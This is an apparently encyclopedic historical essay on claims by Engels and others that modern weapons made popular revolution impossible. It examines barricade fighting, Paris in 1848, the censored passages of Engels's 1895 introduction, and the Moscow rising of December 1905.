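# Past claims that new weapons made popular revolution impossible

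## What the claims say, and how governments fall to revolts

Since the 1890s, several writers have argued that better weapons have put popular revolution out of reach. Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, wrote in 1895 that the street fighting of 1848 had become largely obsolete. The English writer Katharine Chorley concluded in 1943 that rebels cannot defeat an army that holds together, and George Orwell suggested in 1945 that costly, complicated weapons tend to favour despots. Revolutions continued to succeed after each of these statements. A newer version of the argument concerns automated forces, meaning armed or policing machines that could carry out a ruler's orders with few or no people involved who could refuse.

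These writers did not all mean the same thing, and whether later events count against them depends on what exactly they meant.

A revolution is the overthrow of a government through mass participation from below, armed or unarmed. A coup is the seizure of a government by a small group inside the state, usually officers. An insurrection is an armed rising, usually in a city, that tries to take power in days or weeks. Guerrilla war is a long armed struggle by small mobile units that avoid open battle, usually based in the countryside. Insurrection and guerrilla war are methods, and revolution is a result they may not achieve. Most insurrections fail, and a revolution can come about through strikes and crowds with almost no shooting. Revolutions and coups can be hard to tell apart, because officers sometimes remove a ruler while crowds fill the streets, and historians then have to judge how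 much the crowds mattered.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The tactical claim is that rebels using a given method cannot beat troops who fight with modern weapons. Testing it requires a named method and a named weapon, such as barricades and field guns. A counterexample would be a case where rebels used that method and beat troops who had those weapons and fired them. A rising in which the soldiers went home does not refute the claim, and neither does a victory by another method. For example, guerrillas who win from the hills do not refute a claim about barricades.

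The conditional rule is that no revolution succeeds against an intact army, which means an army that obeys orders and that its government is able and willing to use in full. A single clear case of a revolution beating such an army would refute the rule. But the rule becomes impossible to refute if the government's fall is taken as proof that the army was not intact. The army's condition has to be judged on other evidence, such as whether units fired when ordered to, how many men deserted, and whether commanders received orders at all. The words "able and willing" also narrow the rule. A king who will not let his loyal regiments shoot lacks an intact army in this sense, and a critic could fairly object that every exception of that kind makes the rule harder to refute and less informative.

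The absolute claim is that weapons have ended popular revolution whatever soldiers choose to do. This is the strongest of the three claims and the easiest to refute, since one successful revolution after the weapon's arrival is enough. A revolution that succeeds against a divided army refutes the absolute claim but does not refute the conditional rule.

It is easy to slip from the tactical claim to the absolute one. For example, someone might argue that because artillery destroys barricades, the people can no longer overthrow a government, but this assumes that the gunners will fire. The reverse mistake is to cite a successful revolution as evidence against the tactical claim without asking whether the troops fought. Crushed revolts are weaker evidence for the three claims than they seem. We would expect them if any of the claims were true, but also if revolts against an army willing to fight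 merely failed most of the time.

### How barricade fighting worked

For most of the nineteenth century, the method at issue was the barricade. The word comes from *barrique*, French for a cask, because Parisians in the sixteenth century built barricades from empty casks filled with earth or manure. Later Parisians used paving stones and overturned carts and omnibuses, held together with iron railings. *The Insurgent Barricade* (Traugott 2010) documents more than 150 episodes of barricade use in Europe between the sixteenth century and the end of the nineteenth. Barricades were used only in France for the first two hundred years, then reached Belgium in 1787 and spread across the continent in 1848. The four best-known successes, in 1588, 1648, 1830 and February 1848, were all in France.

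A barricade gave cover from musket fire and stopped cavalry, but it was most useful for splitting an army into isolated groups. A column of soldiers could often clear one barricade after another with little resistance. Residents then rebuilt the barricades behind it, cutting the column off from retreat, fresh orders and supplies, while people at the upper windows threw paving stones and furniture. The number of barricades mattered more than the strength of each one. *Bullets and barricades* (Greene, 2016) reproduces figures showing that Parisians built some 4,000 in July 1830, one for every 200 inhabitants. When the chief minister wanted to send columns through the city, a general told him that even 100,000 men could not get across it.

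People behind a barricade could beat troops who were really fighting, but only locally and for a while. In Brussels in 1830, by one account that Traugott cites, a few dozen Belgians at a single barricade held off 800 Dutch infantry and 300 cavalry with four cannon. From that year on, though, governments routinely used artillery against their own cities. Insurgents delayed the troops by building lines of barricades one behind another, and V-shaped ones whose stones packed tighter under cannon fire. But as long as the government and the army command stayed firm, gunners and engineers could bring down even a strong barricade fairly quickly. The insurgents' odds had never been good. House points out in *Controlling Paris* that between 1789 and 1848, French police and soldiers prevented a change of regime far more often than they failed to.

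A barricade could change those odds because it stopped soldiers within talking distance of the people they had come to fight. Insurgents cheered the army, women walked into the ranks with food, and men bared their chests and dared the soldiers to shoot. Traugott retells an episode from February 1848 in which troops drew up twenty-five yards from a barricade and fired a volley into the air. The insurgents also fired into the air, and this went on for fifteen minutes before the soldiers left to applause.

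Experienced insurgents knew they needed troops on their side. During the Paris rising of June 1832, the republican journalist Armand Carrel asked men in the street whether they had a regiment with them. They told him they had them all. "That's too many," Carrel answered. "I just want one!" The rebels had no significant support from the army, and about 30,000 troops and guardsmen defeated some 3,000 of them in two days.

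### Paris in February and June 1848

Two risings in the same city, four months apart, show both outcomes.

The barricade fighting of 1830 brought King Louis-Philippe to the throne. By 1848 only about one French person in a hundred could vote. The law forbade political meetings, so the opposition held banquets to campaign for a wider franchise. The government banned a banquet planned for 22 February. Crowds came out anyway and built the first barricades that day. On the 23rd the government called out the National Guard, the part-time citizens' militia of Paris. According to EBSCO's reference article on the revolution, its members were largely middle class, the class the monarchy depended on for support. Many guardsmen placed themselves between the troops and the crowd and shouted for the dismissal of the chief minister, François Guizot. The king dismissed Guizot that afternoon.

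The fighting died down and might have ended, but in the evening soldiers guarding the Foreign Ministry fired into a crowd and killed 52 people. Overnight Parisians put up more than 1,500 barricades. On the morning of the 24th Marshal Thomas Bugeaud, the new commander, sent four columns into the city, under a royal order to negotiate before opening fire. He soon pulled them back to protect the palace. Around noon the king abdicated, and by that night France had a republican government. According to one press report of the time, there were 50,000 regular soldiers in Paris.

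The republic opened National Workshops to give the unemployed work and pay, and more than 100,000 people enrolled. In June a newly elected, mostly conservative assembly moved to close them. Workers began protesting on the 22nd, and fighting broke out around midday on the 23rd and ended by the 26th. Ohio University's *June Days (June 22-26, 1848)*, an encyclopedia article, reports 250 barricades and about 1,500 dead on the military side and 3,000 among the insurgents, though other accounts include both killed and wounded in the 1,500. The government deported nearly 4,000 more to Algeria.

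Estimates of the government's forces differ widely. Ohio University puts the force under General Eugène Cavaignac, the minister of war, at over 40,000 men, and says the insurgents probably outnumbered them. Marx and Engels, writing in their own newspaper that summer (*Marx and Engels in Neue Rheinische Zeitung June 1848*), listed a garrison of 20,000, up to 25,000 of the new Mobile Guard, 60,000 to 80,000 available National Guards in Paris, and 40,000 to 60,000 guards and soldiers from outside, for a total of 140,000 to 185,000. Much of the gap comes from whether the estimate includes the National Guard, and the Paris figure counts guardsmen who were available, not those who turned out. Marx and Engels also sided with the insurgents and had a reason to stress the odds they faced. On either count, Cavaignac had a large force willing to attack.

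The government's forces held together well enough to win, although not every man in them was loyal. Traugott notes that many insurgents fought in National Guard uniform, and a court martial tried one Guard captain for commanding a barricade. The Mobile Guard, which the republic had created partly to relieve the jobless of Paris, fired on the barricades with the rest of the government's forces.

No new weapon appeared between February and June. The soldiers had cannon both times, and in February one general temporarily ended resistance in a street by having two shots fired down it. So weapons cannot explain why the king fell and the republic survived. Besides the difference in loyalty, the June insurgents had lost the middle-class allies of February and were rising against an assembly that had just been elected under near-universal male suffrage.

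Cavaignac also fought differently. In 1830 and again in February, commanders had sent small detachments to stop barricades as they went up, which scattered their men among people eager to win them over. Cavaignac kept his troops together, let the rising take shape and then attacked its centres with massed force, much as the authorities had successfully done in 1827. When members of the assembly asked why he was letting barricades go up, he told them, "If just one of my companies is disarmed, I'll blow my brains out." He had seen how far a few defections could spread. His plan served to beat barricades and, at least as much, to keep soldiers from the contact that led to refusal. Refusal here means soldiers or police failing to carry out orders against the population, whether they stand aside, desert or change sides.

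Contemporaries disagreed about why the February revolution had succeeded. The writer Pierre-Joseph Proudhon credited the demoralisation of the regime and its troops, while the veteran conspirator Auguste Blanqui credited the king's passivity. Engels later attributed such victories to troops yielding to moral pressure. The evidence supports a mixture of these explanations. The Guard would not fight for Guizot, part of the army did shoot, and the king then held back the forces he had left. His army was not intact by the definition above, largely because that definition requires troops to be "willing", so February is not a counterexample to the conditional rule.

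### What governments changed afterwards

Some of the responses to the revolutions of 1848 were written orders. Bugeaud, who had seen his columns break up in February 1848, took over the garrison of Lyon early in 1849 and told his officers to let no crowd come within two hundred yards. If people kept coming, the troops were to open fire and to treat women and children as the enemy's advance guard. Only the commanding general could talk to rioters.

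Railways allowed a government to draw on soldiers and guardsmen from far outside the capital. A government first did this in June 1848, although some of the provincial contingents arrived only after the fighting had ended. Soldiers from elsewhere had fewer neighbours among the insurgents than the city's own garrison did. Traugott thinks the railway and the telegraph may have hastened the decline of insurrections, almost none of which succeeded in the second half of the century. But he dates the army's growing advantage from its readiness to use artillery in 1830.

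The most famous government response to urban revolt was the rebuilding of Paris in the 1850s and 1860s under Napoleon III and his prefect, Baron Haussmann. In the usual account, the new boulevards gave artillery a clear line of fire and troops a quick way in, and broke up the crowded quarters where revolts began. Hobsbawm (1973), in *Cities and Insurrections*, accepts that fear of revolt shaped the plans in Paris and also in Vienna, where two wide ring roads separated the palace and old city from the suburbs. He doubts that anyone can tell whether the rebuilding made military sense, because the kind of revolution it was meant to stop nearly died out in western Europe after 1848. The one large test was the Paris Commune of 1871, when the main centres of resistance were cut off from each other.

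Traugott is more sceptical and sees little reason to believe that Haussmann or the emperor rebuilt the city to curb rebellion. Insurgents barricaded broad avenues and open squares both before and after the rebuilding. The rebuilding did push much of the working class from the centre to the edges of the city. Growth alone could also reduce rioting. London, which had no Haussmann, stopped being a riotous city at about the time its population grew from one million to two. Hobsbawm attributes this to the city having become too big to riot as a unit.

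Revolutionaries took notice, whatever the planners intended. By the 1880s, the military experts among the socialists, above all Engels, thought an old-style uprising had little chance of success.

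## Engels on barricades and the magazine rifle, 1892 to 1895

Engels served for a year as an army volunteer in the early 1840s, and in the summer of 1849 he was an aide-de-camp in a volunteer corps during the failed uprising in south Germany. In January 1895, the publishing house of the German Social Democratic Party proposed to reissue some articles that Marx had written in 1850 about the revolution in France, and asked Engels to introduce them. He finished on 6 March. Much of Engels's *Introduction to Karl Marx’s The Class Struggles in France 1848 to 1850* concerns economics and elections, but socialists argued for decades about its few pages on street fighting.

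The party had grown large without violence. Its vote rose from 102,000 in 1871 to 1,787,000 in 1893, over a quarter of the total, although a law banned its organisations and press from 1878 to 1890. In December 1894 the government put a new bill against subversion before the Reichstag, the German parliament. The party's leaders feared that a careless sentence about revolution would help the bill pass.

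### Why insurgents had sometimes won

Engels thought that insurgents had hardly ever beaten soldiers in a direct fight, even in the years when barricades worked. He called such a victory "one of the rarest exceptions" and wrote that insurgents had seldom counted on one. Instead, they tried to make the troops yield to "moral influences", which play little or no part in a war between two countries. If they succeeded, the troops failed to respond or the commanders panicked, and the insurgents won. If they did not, the army won through its equipment, training, discipline and single command, even where the insurgents had more men.

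Engels argued that the most insurgents could do tactically was to build one barricade well and defend it. They could rarely send help from one position to another, hold men in reserve or concentrate for an attack, so they mostly stayed where they were and waited. They also nearly always lacked artillery and trained engineers. Engels thought the barricade fighting in Paris in June 1848, Vienna in October 1848 and Dresden in May 1849 was as heroic as any, but the insurgents lost in all three cities once army commanders set political considerations aside and could still rely on their soldiers.

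Engels attributed the successes to weaknesses on the government's side. In Paris in July 1830 and February 1848, and in most of the street battles in Spain, a civic guard stood between the army and the insurgents. The guard either joined the rising or wavered so much that the regular troops wavered too, and it also supplied the insurgents with weapons. In Berlin in March 1848, fresh fighters joined the insurgents overnight, the troops were exhausted and short of good rations, and their commanders failed to act. In every case, Engels concluded, the troops had failed to respond, or their commanders could not decide or were not free to act. Even in its best years, therefore, the barricade had "more of a moral than a material effect". By moral effect he meant an insurrection's effect on soldiers' willingness to fight, as opposed to the physical damage it does them.

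Engels's claim is close to the conditional rule that no revolution succeeds against an intact army, but it is weaker because he allowed for rare exceptions and was writing about insurrections in city streets, which are only one route to a revolution. His explanation is also less circular than it might look. To show that the Berlin garrison had faltered, he pointed to its rations, its fatigue and the state of its command, which a historian could check, and did not rely merely on its defeat. He offered no such detail for the Spanish cases.

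Paris in July 1830 fits Engels's account of barricade tactics less well. The barricades there isolated whole columns of troops, a much larger material effect than the competent defence of a single barricade. But isolated and hungry soldiers are also easier to win over, so in practice the material effect often produced the moral one. Engels himself counted poor rations among the causes of the victory in Berlin.

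### What had changed since 1848

Engels thought that the outlook for street fighting was already poor in 1849 and that nearly everything since then had favoured the army. The table sorts the factors he cited into those that helped troops to fight and those that made them willing to.

| Change | How Engels described it | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Garrisons | Paris and Berlin had grown less than fourfold since 1848, and their garrisons by more than that | Ability to fight |
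| Railways | They could more than double a garrison in 24 hours and turn it into a huge army in 48 | Ability to fight |
| Rifles | The magazine rifle shot four times as far, ten times as accurately and ten times as fast as the gun of 1848 | Ability to fight |
| Artillery | One explosive shell could demolish the best barricade | Ability to fight |
| Engineers | Dynamite had replaced the pickaxe for breaking through walls | Ability to fight |
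| Ammunition | Insurgents could no longer make their own, because each type of gun needed its own factory-made cartridge | Ability to fight, by weakening the other side |
| Streets | New districts had long, straight, broad streets that suited the new guns | Ability to fight |
| Tactics | By 1849 officers went round barricades, through gardens, yards and houses | Ability to fight |
| Allies | The middle classes had gone over to the governments, so the "people" were divided | Willingness to fight |
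| Soldiers' view of insurgents | By 1849 soldiers saw rebels and plunderers behind the barricade and no longer "the people" | Willingness to fight |

Only the last two entries concern willingness, and neither involves weapons. Both changes had begun by 1849, when infantrymen still carried muzzle-loaders. Officers had also begun going round barricades by then, a tactic Engels thought worked nine times out of ten with a little skill. By his account, the barricade had largely stopped working before armies had the magazine rifle. The new weapons are a good reason to think it would not come back, but they explain much less about why it had failed.

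Engels also wrote that a rising with which all sections of the people sympathised was "hardly likely to recur", because the middle classes would probably never again gather round the workers so completely. This political forecast may have mattered more to his argument than the rifle did. By his own theory, soldiers had hesitated mainly because the public was united behind the rising, and a divided public would remove that reason.

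Some of the entries could belong in both groups. Engels valued railways for the number of troops they could deliver, but they also brought in outsiders with fewer ties to the insurgents. A longer-range rifle let an officer keep his men out of talking distance, as Bugeaud had tried to do at Lyon. Engels drew neither conclusion, but if they are right, some of the new technology made soldiers less likely to refuse orders as well as more dangerous.

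Engels pointed out that insurgents could no longer make their own ammunition from powder and lead, as they had up to 1848. By 1895 a captured rifle was useless without the one cartridge that fitted it, and only large factories made those. The hunting guns in gun shops were no match for an army rifle even at close range, and the police could have part of the lock removed from them beforehand. Engels noted that more men with military training might now join a rising, but that it would be harder to arm them. It follows, though he did not put it this way, that insurgents needed the army's stores or its men, which made every regiment that joined them more valuable than before.

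### What Engels still expected from street fighting

Engels had reached much the same view of the new weapons more than two years earlier, in his *Letter to Paul Lafargue, November 3, 1892*. Lafargue was a French socialist and Marx's son-in-law. Newspapers had reported the ghastly effects of new French projectiles in Dahomey, in West Africa, and a young Viennese doctor had told Engels about similar wounds from Austrian projectiles used during a strike. Engels wrote that people in danger of being shot to bits like that would want to know why. He was thinking here about how better weapons could make people less willing to rebel and so discourage a rising before it began, an effect that does not appear in his 1895 list.

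He went on to tell Lafargue that the era of barricades and street fighting had gone for good, adding that "if the military fight, resistance becomes madness." That condition makes this the tactical claim, because the outcome of a rising still depended on what the soldiers did. Without it, Engels would have been making something like the absolute claim, at least for cities. He concluded that revolutionaries needed new tactics but admitted that he had not yet decided what they should be.

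Engels softened "gone for good" exactly a year later, in a letter to Karl Kautsky, the editor of the party's theoretical journal. According to Callesen's *Engels on Revolutionary Tactics, 1889-1895*, he thought barricades might still be quite useful for setting off a revolution if 30 to 40 per cent of the soldiers had become socialists.

In his 1895 introduction, Engels asked whether street fighting would play no further role, and answered "Certainly not." He thought conditions had become far worse for civilian fighters, who could win only if other factors made up for the disadvantage. He expected street fighting to occur less often at the beginning of a great revolution than in its later stages, and with larger forces. Those forces might prefer an open attack to waiting behind barricades, as Parisians had on 4 September and 31 October 1870. In neither of these examples did a crowd defeat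 an army that was fighting. On 4 September crowds brought down the empire of Napoleon III against almost no resistance, and on 31 October insurgents held the city hall for some hours before the government recovered it.

Engels also denied that a government could destroy a party of millions by force, which he called "too much even for all the magazine rifles of Europe and America". He thought a massacre like that of 1871, when the army crushed the Paris Commune, could set the German party back for some time and make the eventual struggle longer and bloodier. This was his main reason for avoiding a clash, though he thought the party would recover in the end.

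Engels had some grounds for confidence that the party could survive repression. Under the anti-socialist law its vote fell from 493,000 in 1877 to 312,000 in 1881, then more than quadrupled by 1890. But that law closed newspapers and banned meetings, and a government willing to shoot would be a harder test. Engels wrote that the French movement had needed years to recover from 1871. A party can also survive repression without coming near power, so his sentence about rifles is better evidence of what he believed than of what was true. It does show that he did not believe new weapons had made popular revolution impossible.

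### Votes and soldiers

Engels recommended that the party continue as it was. Elections let it count its supporters every three years, which protected it from acting too early or too timidly. Campaigns gave it access to people who had never listened to socialists, and the Reichstag gave its members a platform. He thought governments had come to fear the party's legal activity more than its illegal activity. He predicted that if its growth continued, the party would win most of the small farmers and shopkeepers by the end of the century and become the decisive power in the country.

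However, a socialist majority in the Reichstag would not have controlled the army, because the Reichstag, as Callesen points out, had very limited powers over the emperor and his ministers. Some conservatives were openly discussing a coup from above, and Engels thought it might be the only option the government had left.

Engels's answer to this problem was conscription, and he had worked it out a decade earlier. In his *Letter to Paul Lafargue, Mid-December 1884*, he wrote that far too many soldiers and non-commissioned officers already belonged to the party for anyone to preach a riot with the slightest chance of success, because these men knew that the decisive change had to happen in the ranks. Given rapid-firing arms, the revolution was "bound to begin in the army". Germans could not vote until they were twenty-five, so election results did not include men between twenty-one and twenty-five,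 who were in the barracks. The government knew that more socialist conscripts arrived every year.

In this letter, Engels responds to a better weapon by looking for the revolution among the people who carry it. Someone who held the absolute claim would instead have concluded that revolution was now impossible.

In May 1893, Engels told the French newspaper *Le Figaro* that the party's vote also showed how many supporters it had in the army. He reckoned that one and a half million votes among ten million electors meant about one soldier in six, and that three and a half million votes would mean half the army. When the interviewer doubted that socialist soldiers would stay true to their principles in a revolution, Engels replied that once the party had a majority, German troops would not fire on the people, doing consciously what French troops had once done by instinct.

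The calculation is shaky. Three and a half million is half of the roughly seven million Germans who usually voted, but only about a third of the ten million electors he had used for his first figure. At the election a month later, the party polled about half of what he had hoped for. The support was also in the wrong places, since the core regiments of the Prussian army, as Callesen notes, recruited in the countryside. This is why Engels cared so much about farm labourers, and the rural vote of 1893 disappointed him. Voting socialist was also much less risky than joining a mutiny. Callesen suspects that Engels may have treated socialist voters as committed revolutionaries, though he does not think anyone can settle the point.

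The army appears once more at the end of the introduction, in a story about ancient Rome. Engels describes the Christians as a "party of overthrow" that had spread through the empire and won many followers in the legions. The emperor Diocletian banned their meetings, barred them from even the rank of corporal and began a great persecution in 303. Seventeen years later most of the army was Christian, and the next ruler of the whole empire made Christianity the state religion. Engels makes the parallel with the socialists explicit by pretending to slip and calling Diocletian's decree an anti-socialist law.

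### What the party cut

The party's executive read the text and asked Engels to tone it down, because of the bill before the Reichstag. Modern editions follow the printer's galleys, checked against Engels's manuscript, and they mark seven places where the two printings of 1895 differ from what he first wrote. Those printings left out or changed:

- the sentence telling readers to keep the barricade's moral effect in view when they judged the prospects of future street fighting;
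- the whole paragraph on future street fighting, including "Certainly not" and the remark about the later stages of a revolution;
- the phrase about what the masses were "fighting for, body and soul", which became what they were "coming out for";
- a remark that socialists everywhere had given up launching unprepared attacks;
- the advice to keep the party's "shock force" intact "until the decisive day" and not waste it in skirmishes;
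- a warning that after a massacre this force might not be available at the critical moment, and the words "decisive combat", which became "decision";
- the end of a passage on the German constitution, where Engels wrote that if the government broke it the party could do as it pleased, and would hardly announce its plans in advance.

The printed text kept the argument against barricades, including the points about rifles, shells and straight streets, but omitted the paragraph that limited it. A reader in 1895 could therefore easily conclude that Engels had declared street fighting finished. A careful reader could still find hints to the contrary, because the text kept the statement that insurgents won when troops failed to respond, the claim that foreign socialists had a right to make revolutions, and the passage about the Roman legions. It also kept the principle that when one side breaks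 a contract the other is no longer bound, but omitted the threat that followed.

On 8 March 1895 Engels wrote to Richard Fischer, who was handling the edition in Berlin, that he had adopted the proposed changes with three exceptions, though he could not see what was objectionable in about half of the passages. In one of the three, Fischer wanted to delete "presently" from a sentence about how much the party gained from keeping within the law. Engels refused because the deletion would have turned a temporary tactic into a permanent one. In the published sentence, the party is doing well out of legality "just now".

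In the same letter, Engels told Fischer that no party in any country would give up the right to resist illegality by force of arms. He held that the duty to obey the law was legal, not moral, and that it ended when those in power broke the law. He was for legality as long as it suited the party, "but not legality at any price". He also wrote that French, Italian and Austrian socialists would read the introduction, and that he could not compromise himself in their eyes beyond a certain point.

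On 30 March the party's newspaper, *Vorwärts*, edited by Wilhelm Liebknecht, ran a leading article on how revolutions are made today, with selected extracts from the introduction, without asking Engels. In his *Letter to Karl Kautsky, April 1, 1895*, Engels complained that the trimming made him look like "a peaceful worshipper of legality" at any price, and hoped that the fuller printing in Kautsky's journal, *Die Neue Zeit*, would wipe out this "disgraceful impression". Two days later he wrote to Lafargue that Liebknecht had taken everything that could support peace at any price. In the extract of that letter in *Marx-Engels Correspondence 1895*, Engels recommended these tactics only for the Germany of that day, and even there with an important proviso. He wrote that socialists in France, Belgium, Italy and Austria could not follow them in full, and that in Germany they might become inapplicable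 tomorrow.

*Die Neue Zeit* printed the introduction with the same cuts as the book. The Reichstag voted the bill down in May, which removed the reason for the cuts, but the party still did not publish the full text. Engels died in August. Because the manuscript and the corrected galleys survived, later editors could restore the missing passages. According to the notes to the Engels text, the first complete English version was a New York edition of 1922. *Die Neue Zeit* published part of Engels's letter to Kautsky in 1908, but his letter to Lafargue about barricades did not appear until 1959, and his letter to Fischer until 1967. For decades, many people who argued about Engels's position therefore had only part of the evidence.

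### Reformist and revolutionary readings

After Engels's death, some socialists cited the introduction as proof that he had come to accept a peaceful transition through parliament. Even the full text gave them support, since Engels writes there that the "overthrowers" were thriving far better on legal methods than on illegal ones, and that the party's growth was as steady and tranquil as a natural process. He says the time of surprise attacks by small minorities at the head of unaware masses is over, and he calls it crazy to let the government lure workers into a street fight. He also agreed to most of the changes, and until *Vorwärts* published its extracts, he described his text as toned down, not falsified.

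The revolutionary reading relies on the missing passages and the letters, in which Engels expects a decisive day, wants the party's forces intact for it, and allows for street fighting once a revolution is under way. On this reading, the ballot was a way to assemble a majority and, through conscription, to take the army away from the government without a battle. Legality was the right policy as long as the government kept to it, and Engels doubted that it would.

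The evidence favours the revolutionary reading on the narrower question of whether Engels had renounced force. He told Fischer, Kautsky and Lafargue plainly that he had not, within a month of finishing the text. He had a reason to sound more radical in private, especially to foreign comrades whose good opinion he valued, but he was, if anything, blunter with Fischer, a member of the cautious Berlin leadership, than with Lafargue. The disputed phrase "just now" is also in the published version.

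It is much less clear how Engels expected power to change hands. Callesen, who co-edited Engels's correspondence with the Austrian socialist leader Victor Adler, thinks the reformist reading oversimplifies him and regrets that people call the introduction Engels's political testament. On Callesen's reading, Engels favoured armed revolution as the way to a new society and rejected barricades as obsolete, but then found a use for them in persuading the undecided. Callesen thinks Engels probably expected a mass movement, not necessarily a majority, to face a ruling class that could no longer count on its soldiers.

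The dispute matters less to the argument about weapons than to the history of socialism. Readers on both sides could accept that people behind barricades would lose to troops who had magazine rifles and were willing to fire. A reformist could treat this as a reason to give up on insurrection, and a revolutionary could treat it as a reason to win over the soldiers first. Kautsky and Lenin both revised the verdict on barricades after the Moscow rising of December 1905, ten years after Engels's death, and Rosa Luxemburg later blamed the introduction for the party's passivity. Engels himself had mentioned 1898 as the year of a possible breakthrough in Germany, but Adler never got an answer when he asked him why he had picked that year.

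## The Russian and German revolutions as tests, 1905 to 1919

The first serious test of Engels's argument came in Moscow in December 1905. Russia had just lost a war with Japan, and in October a general strike had forced Tsar Nicholas II to promise civil liberties and an elected legislature in the October Manifesto. (Russian dates follow the Julian calendar, which then ran thirteen days behind the western one.) Many soldiers, most of them peasants, concluded that the old rules no longer bound them either. Bushnell (1985), in *Mutiny amid Repression*, counts 211 mutinies between 17 October and the end of the year, excluding units that merely ignored their officers. These mutinies affected a third of the infantry units in European Russia.

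### Moscow, December 1905

Mutiny reached the Moscow garrison in the last week of November. On the night of the 27th, army engineers offered to seize the arsenal and start a rising, but the socialists who led the Moscow Soviet, a council of workers' deputies, told them to wait until the workers were ready. On 2 December the Rostov Grenadiers drove out their officers and elected a committee. No regimental commander in the city would vouch for his own men against the mutineers. Then civilians crowded into the barracks asking for weapons and help, which made the soldiers nervous and later hostile. The men had also heard that reforms were coming and that those who had served their time would soon go home, and on the 4th they arrested their own committee.

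Two days later the Soviet called a general strike that was to grow into an armed uprising. Its leaders still expected the garrison to join them and had made no plans to attack anything.

In *Lessons of the Moscow Uprising*, Lenin (1906) reported that the new governor-general, Admiral Fyodor Dubasov, had said only 5,000 of the garrison's 15,000 men were reliable. The figure of 15,000 may be too high. Bushnell puts the garrison at 17,000 in mid-November, but the army was sending reservists home, and by early December there were perhaps 5,000 infantry and 2,600 other troops, plus 1,800 armed police. The garrison commander reported that he had 1,850 infantrymen to guard buildings and operate on the streets. Dubasov begged the government in St Petersburg for reinforcements, and at first it told him it had none to spare.

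The strike began on 7 December. For two days soldiers chatted with demonstrators, and the cavalry made little real effort to break up crowds. The Soviet's executive told workers to talk to the troops and avoid clashes because, as Trotsky recalled, everyone understood that the army would decide the outcome. On the evening of the 9th, troops surrounded a school where armed workers' squads were meeting and fired on it with artillery and machine guns. People began building barricades that day, and by the 10th gunners were clearing streets in the city centre.

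Unlike the Parisians of 1848, the Moscow insurgents left most of their barricades unmanned. The Irish socialist James Connolly, who was training a workers' militia in Dublin, described their methods in *Insurrectionary Warfare* (1915), a series of articles. He relied largely on the English war correspondent Henry Nevinson, who was in Moscow and counted 130 barricades one morning but had still not seen half of the total. The barricades kept cavalry out and slowed the infantry, who could not tell in advance which ones were empty. As scouts crept up to a barricade, men hidden on both sides of the street shot at them with revolvers from about fifteen paces. By the time the army had brought up its guns and wrecked the houses, the gunmen had escaped through the courtyards behind.

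Very few people fought like this. The government claimed that there were 15,000 insurgents, and the revolutionaries claimed 500. Connolly preferred about 1,500, an estimate Nevinson got from an investigator friendly to the rising. The insurgents had only 80 rifles. About 150,000 people had answered the call to strike, but the organisers gave most of them nothing to do.

By 15 December the troops had confined the rising to the Presnya district. The Mensheviks, the more cautious wing of the Russian Social Democrats, had decided to give up on the 14th because the army had not joined the rising. The Bolsheviks, Lenin's wing, decided the same on the night of the 15th. The Semyonovsky Regiment of the Guards arrived from St Petersburg that day and attacked Presnya on the 17th. Lenin wrote that the regiment crushed the last stronghold of the rising, whereas Bushnell says it broke through undefended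 barricades after the local garrison had settled the outcome. Bushnell's dates support him, although the news that the Guards had come may have made it easier to give up. In the city about 700 civilians died and 2,000 were wounded, while the troops lost 10 dead and 54 wounded.

### How the government kept its waverers

Dubasov's officers began by sorting their men. They completely trusted only one infantry regiment, the Astrakhan Grenadiers, whose honorary commander was the tsar and who received presents from his family. They used it as the core of mixed companies of picked men from every unit, separating soldiers who might have refused orders together. Private citizens gave money, and the Astrakhan regiment alone got 500 roubles. Officers increased the rations, added a lot of vodka and spread rumours that civilians were attacking soldiers. Lenin's list of methods also includes gifts of watches,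 threats, and locking up or disarming the men whom officers trusted least.

Speed also affected whether soldiers joined the uprising. According to Lenin, soldiers were marching down a Moscow street on 9 December, singing the *Marseillaise*, on their way to join the insurgents. Workers sent delegates to meet them, but General Malakhov galloped up first. He made the soldiers hesitate with a passionate speech, surrounded them with dragoons and marched them back to barracks. Lenin thought much the same had happened at several other barracks.

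These factors only partly explain why men who were mutinous on 2 December were shooting civilians a week later. Bushnell thinks the fighting itself did most to change their minds. Soldiers became more brutal as they began to take casualties, although the Soviet's newspaper predicted on 11 December that the bloodshed would appal them and bring them over. In the southern city of Rostov-on-Don, workers took the railway station on the 13th by marching in, and the soldiers there stood among them and disobeyed an order to fire. After a few days of shooting and bombs, the secret police reported that the garrison was furious with the revolutionaries, and the garrison went on to crush the rising.

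Soldiers also watched to see who was winning. The men of one Moscow regiment told an agitator, in tears, that they could not come out for the workers but would join them once the workers had won. The garrison of Piatigorsk, in the Caucasus, ran its own affairs for weeks after a strike cut the town off, and no clashes with revolutionaries had embittered its soldiers. On 24 December newspapers arrived reporting that the government was winning everywhere. Two days later the soldiers were confiscating weapons from civilians, and soon they were marching with a punitive expedition.

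Engels had written that the moral effect of a barricade favoured the insurgents, but in Moscow it worked against them once the shooting began. The ambushes protected the insurgents better than old-fashioned barricades did, but they also made it harder to win over the troops, because soldiers facing a hidden gunman had nobody to talk to and good reason to be frightened.

### Kautsky, Lenin and Plekhanov on the defeat

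Karl Kautsky, by then the leading theorist of German socialism, wrote about Moscow within weeks. Lenin's *The Russian Revolution and the Tasks of the Proletariat* quotes his article at length. Kautsky compared the defeat with that of the Paris workers in June 1848 and thought it much less final. Workers in other Russian cities had not been beaten, the peasants were in revolt instead of siding with the government, and the economy was getting worse. He also argued that June 1848 had ended the old barricade tactics, but Moscow marked the beginning of "new barricade tactics", since a handful of insurgents had held out for two weeks against superior forces with modern artillery. He concluded that socialists must revise Engels's opinion that the time for barricades was over for good.

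Lenin agreed and described the tactics. He thought it folly to defend barricades with revolvers or to face artillery in crowds, and wanted mobile squads of ten, three or even two people to fight as guerrillas. He pointed out that revolutionaries could use new weapons too. The war with Japan had produced the hand grenade, factories were selling automatic rifles, and workers could learn to make bombs.

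Some Russian socialists held that nobody could fight modern troops, so the troops themselves must become revolutionary. Lenin agreed that an uprising had no serious prospects unless it affected the army, but he thought it naive to expect persuasion to make soldiers change sides all at once. He expected them to waver, and then both sides would have to fight for them. In his view, the government had done so more energetically than the revolutionaries, who should have had bomb-throwers waiting for men like Malakhov. He wanted "a physical struggle for the troops" alongside the usual propaganda.

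Georgi Plekhanov, the founder of Russian Marxism, drew the opposite conclusion. Lenin, attacking his view, quotes him as saying that the strike was untimely and that the workers "should not have taken to arms". This fitted Plekhanov's general view of the revolution. *Plekhanov, international socialism, and the revolution of 1905* explains that he believed Russia was ready only for a liberal revolution, in which workers needed middle-class allies.

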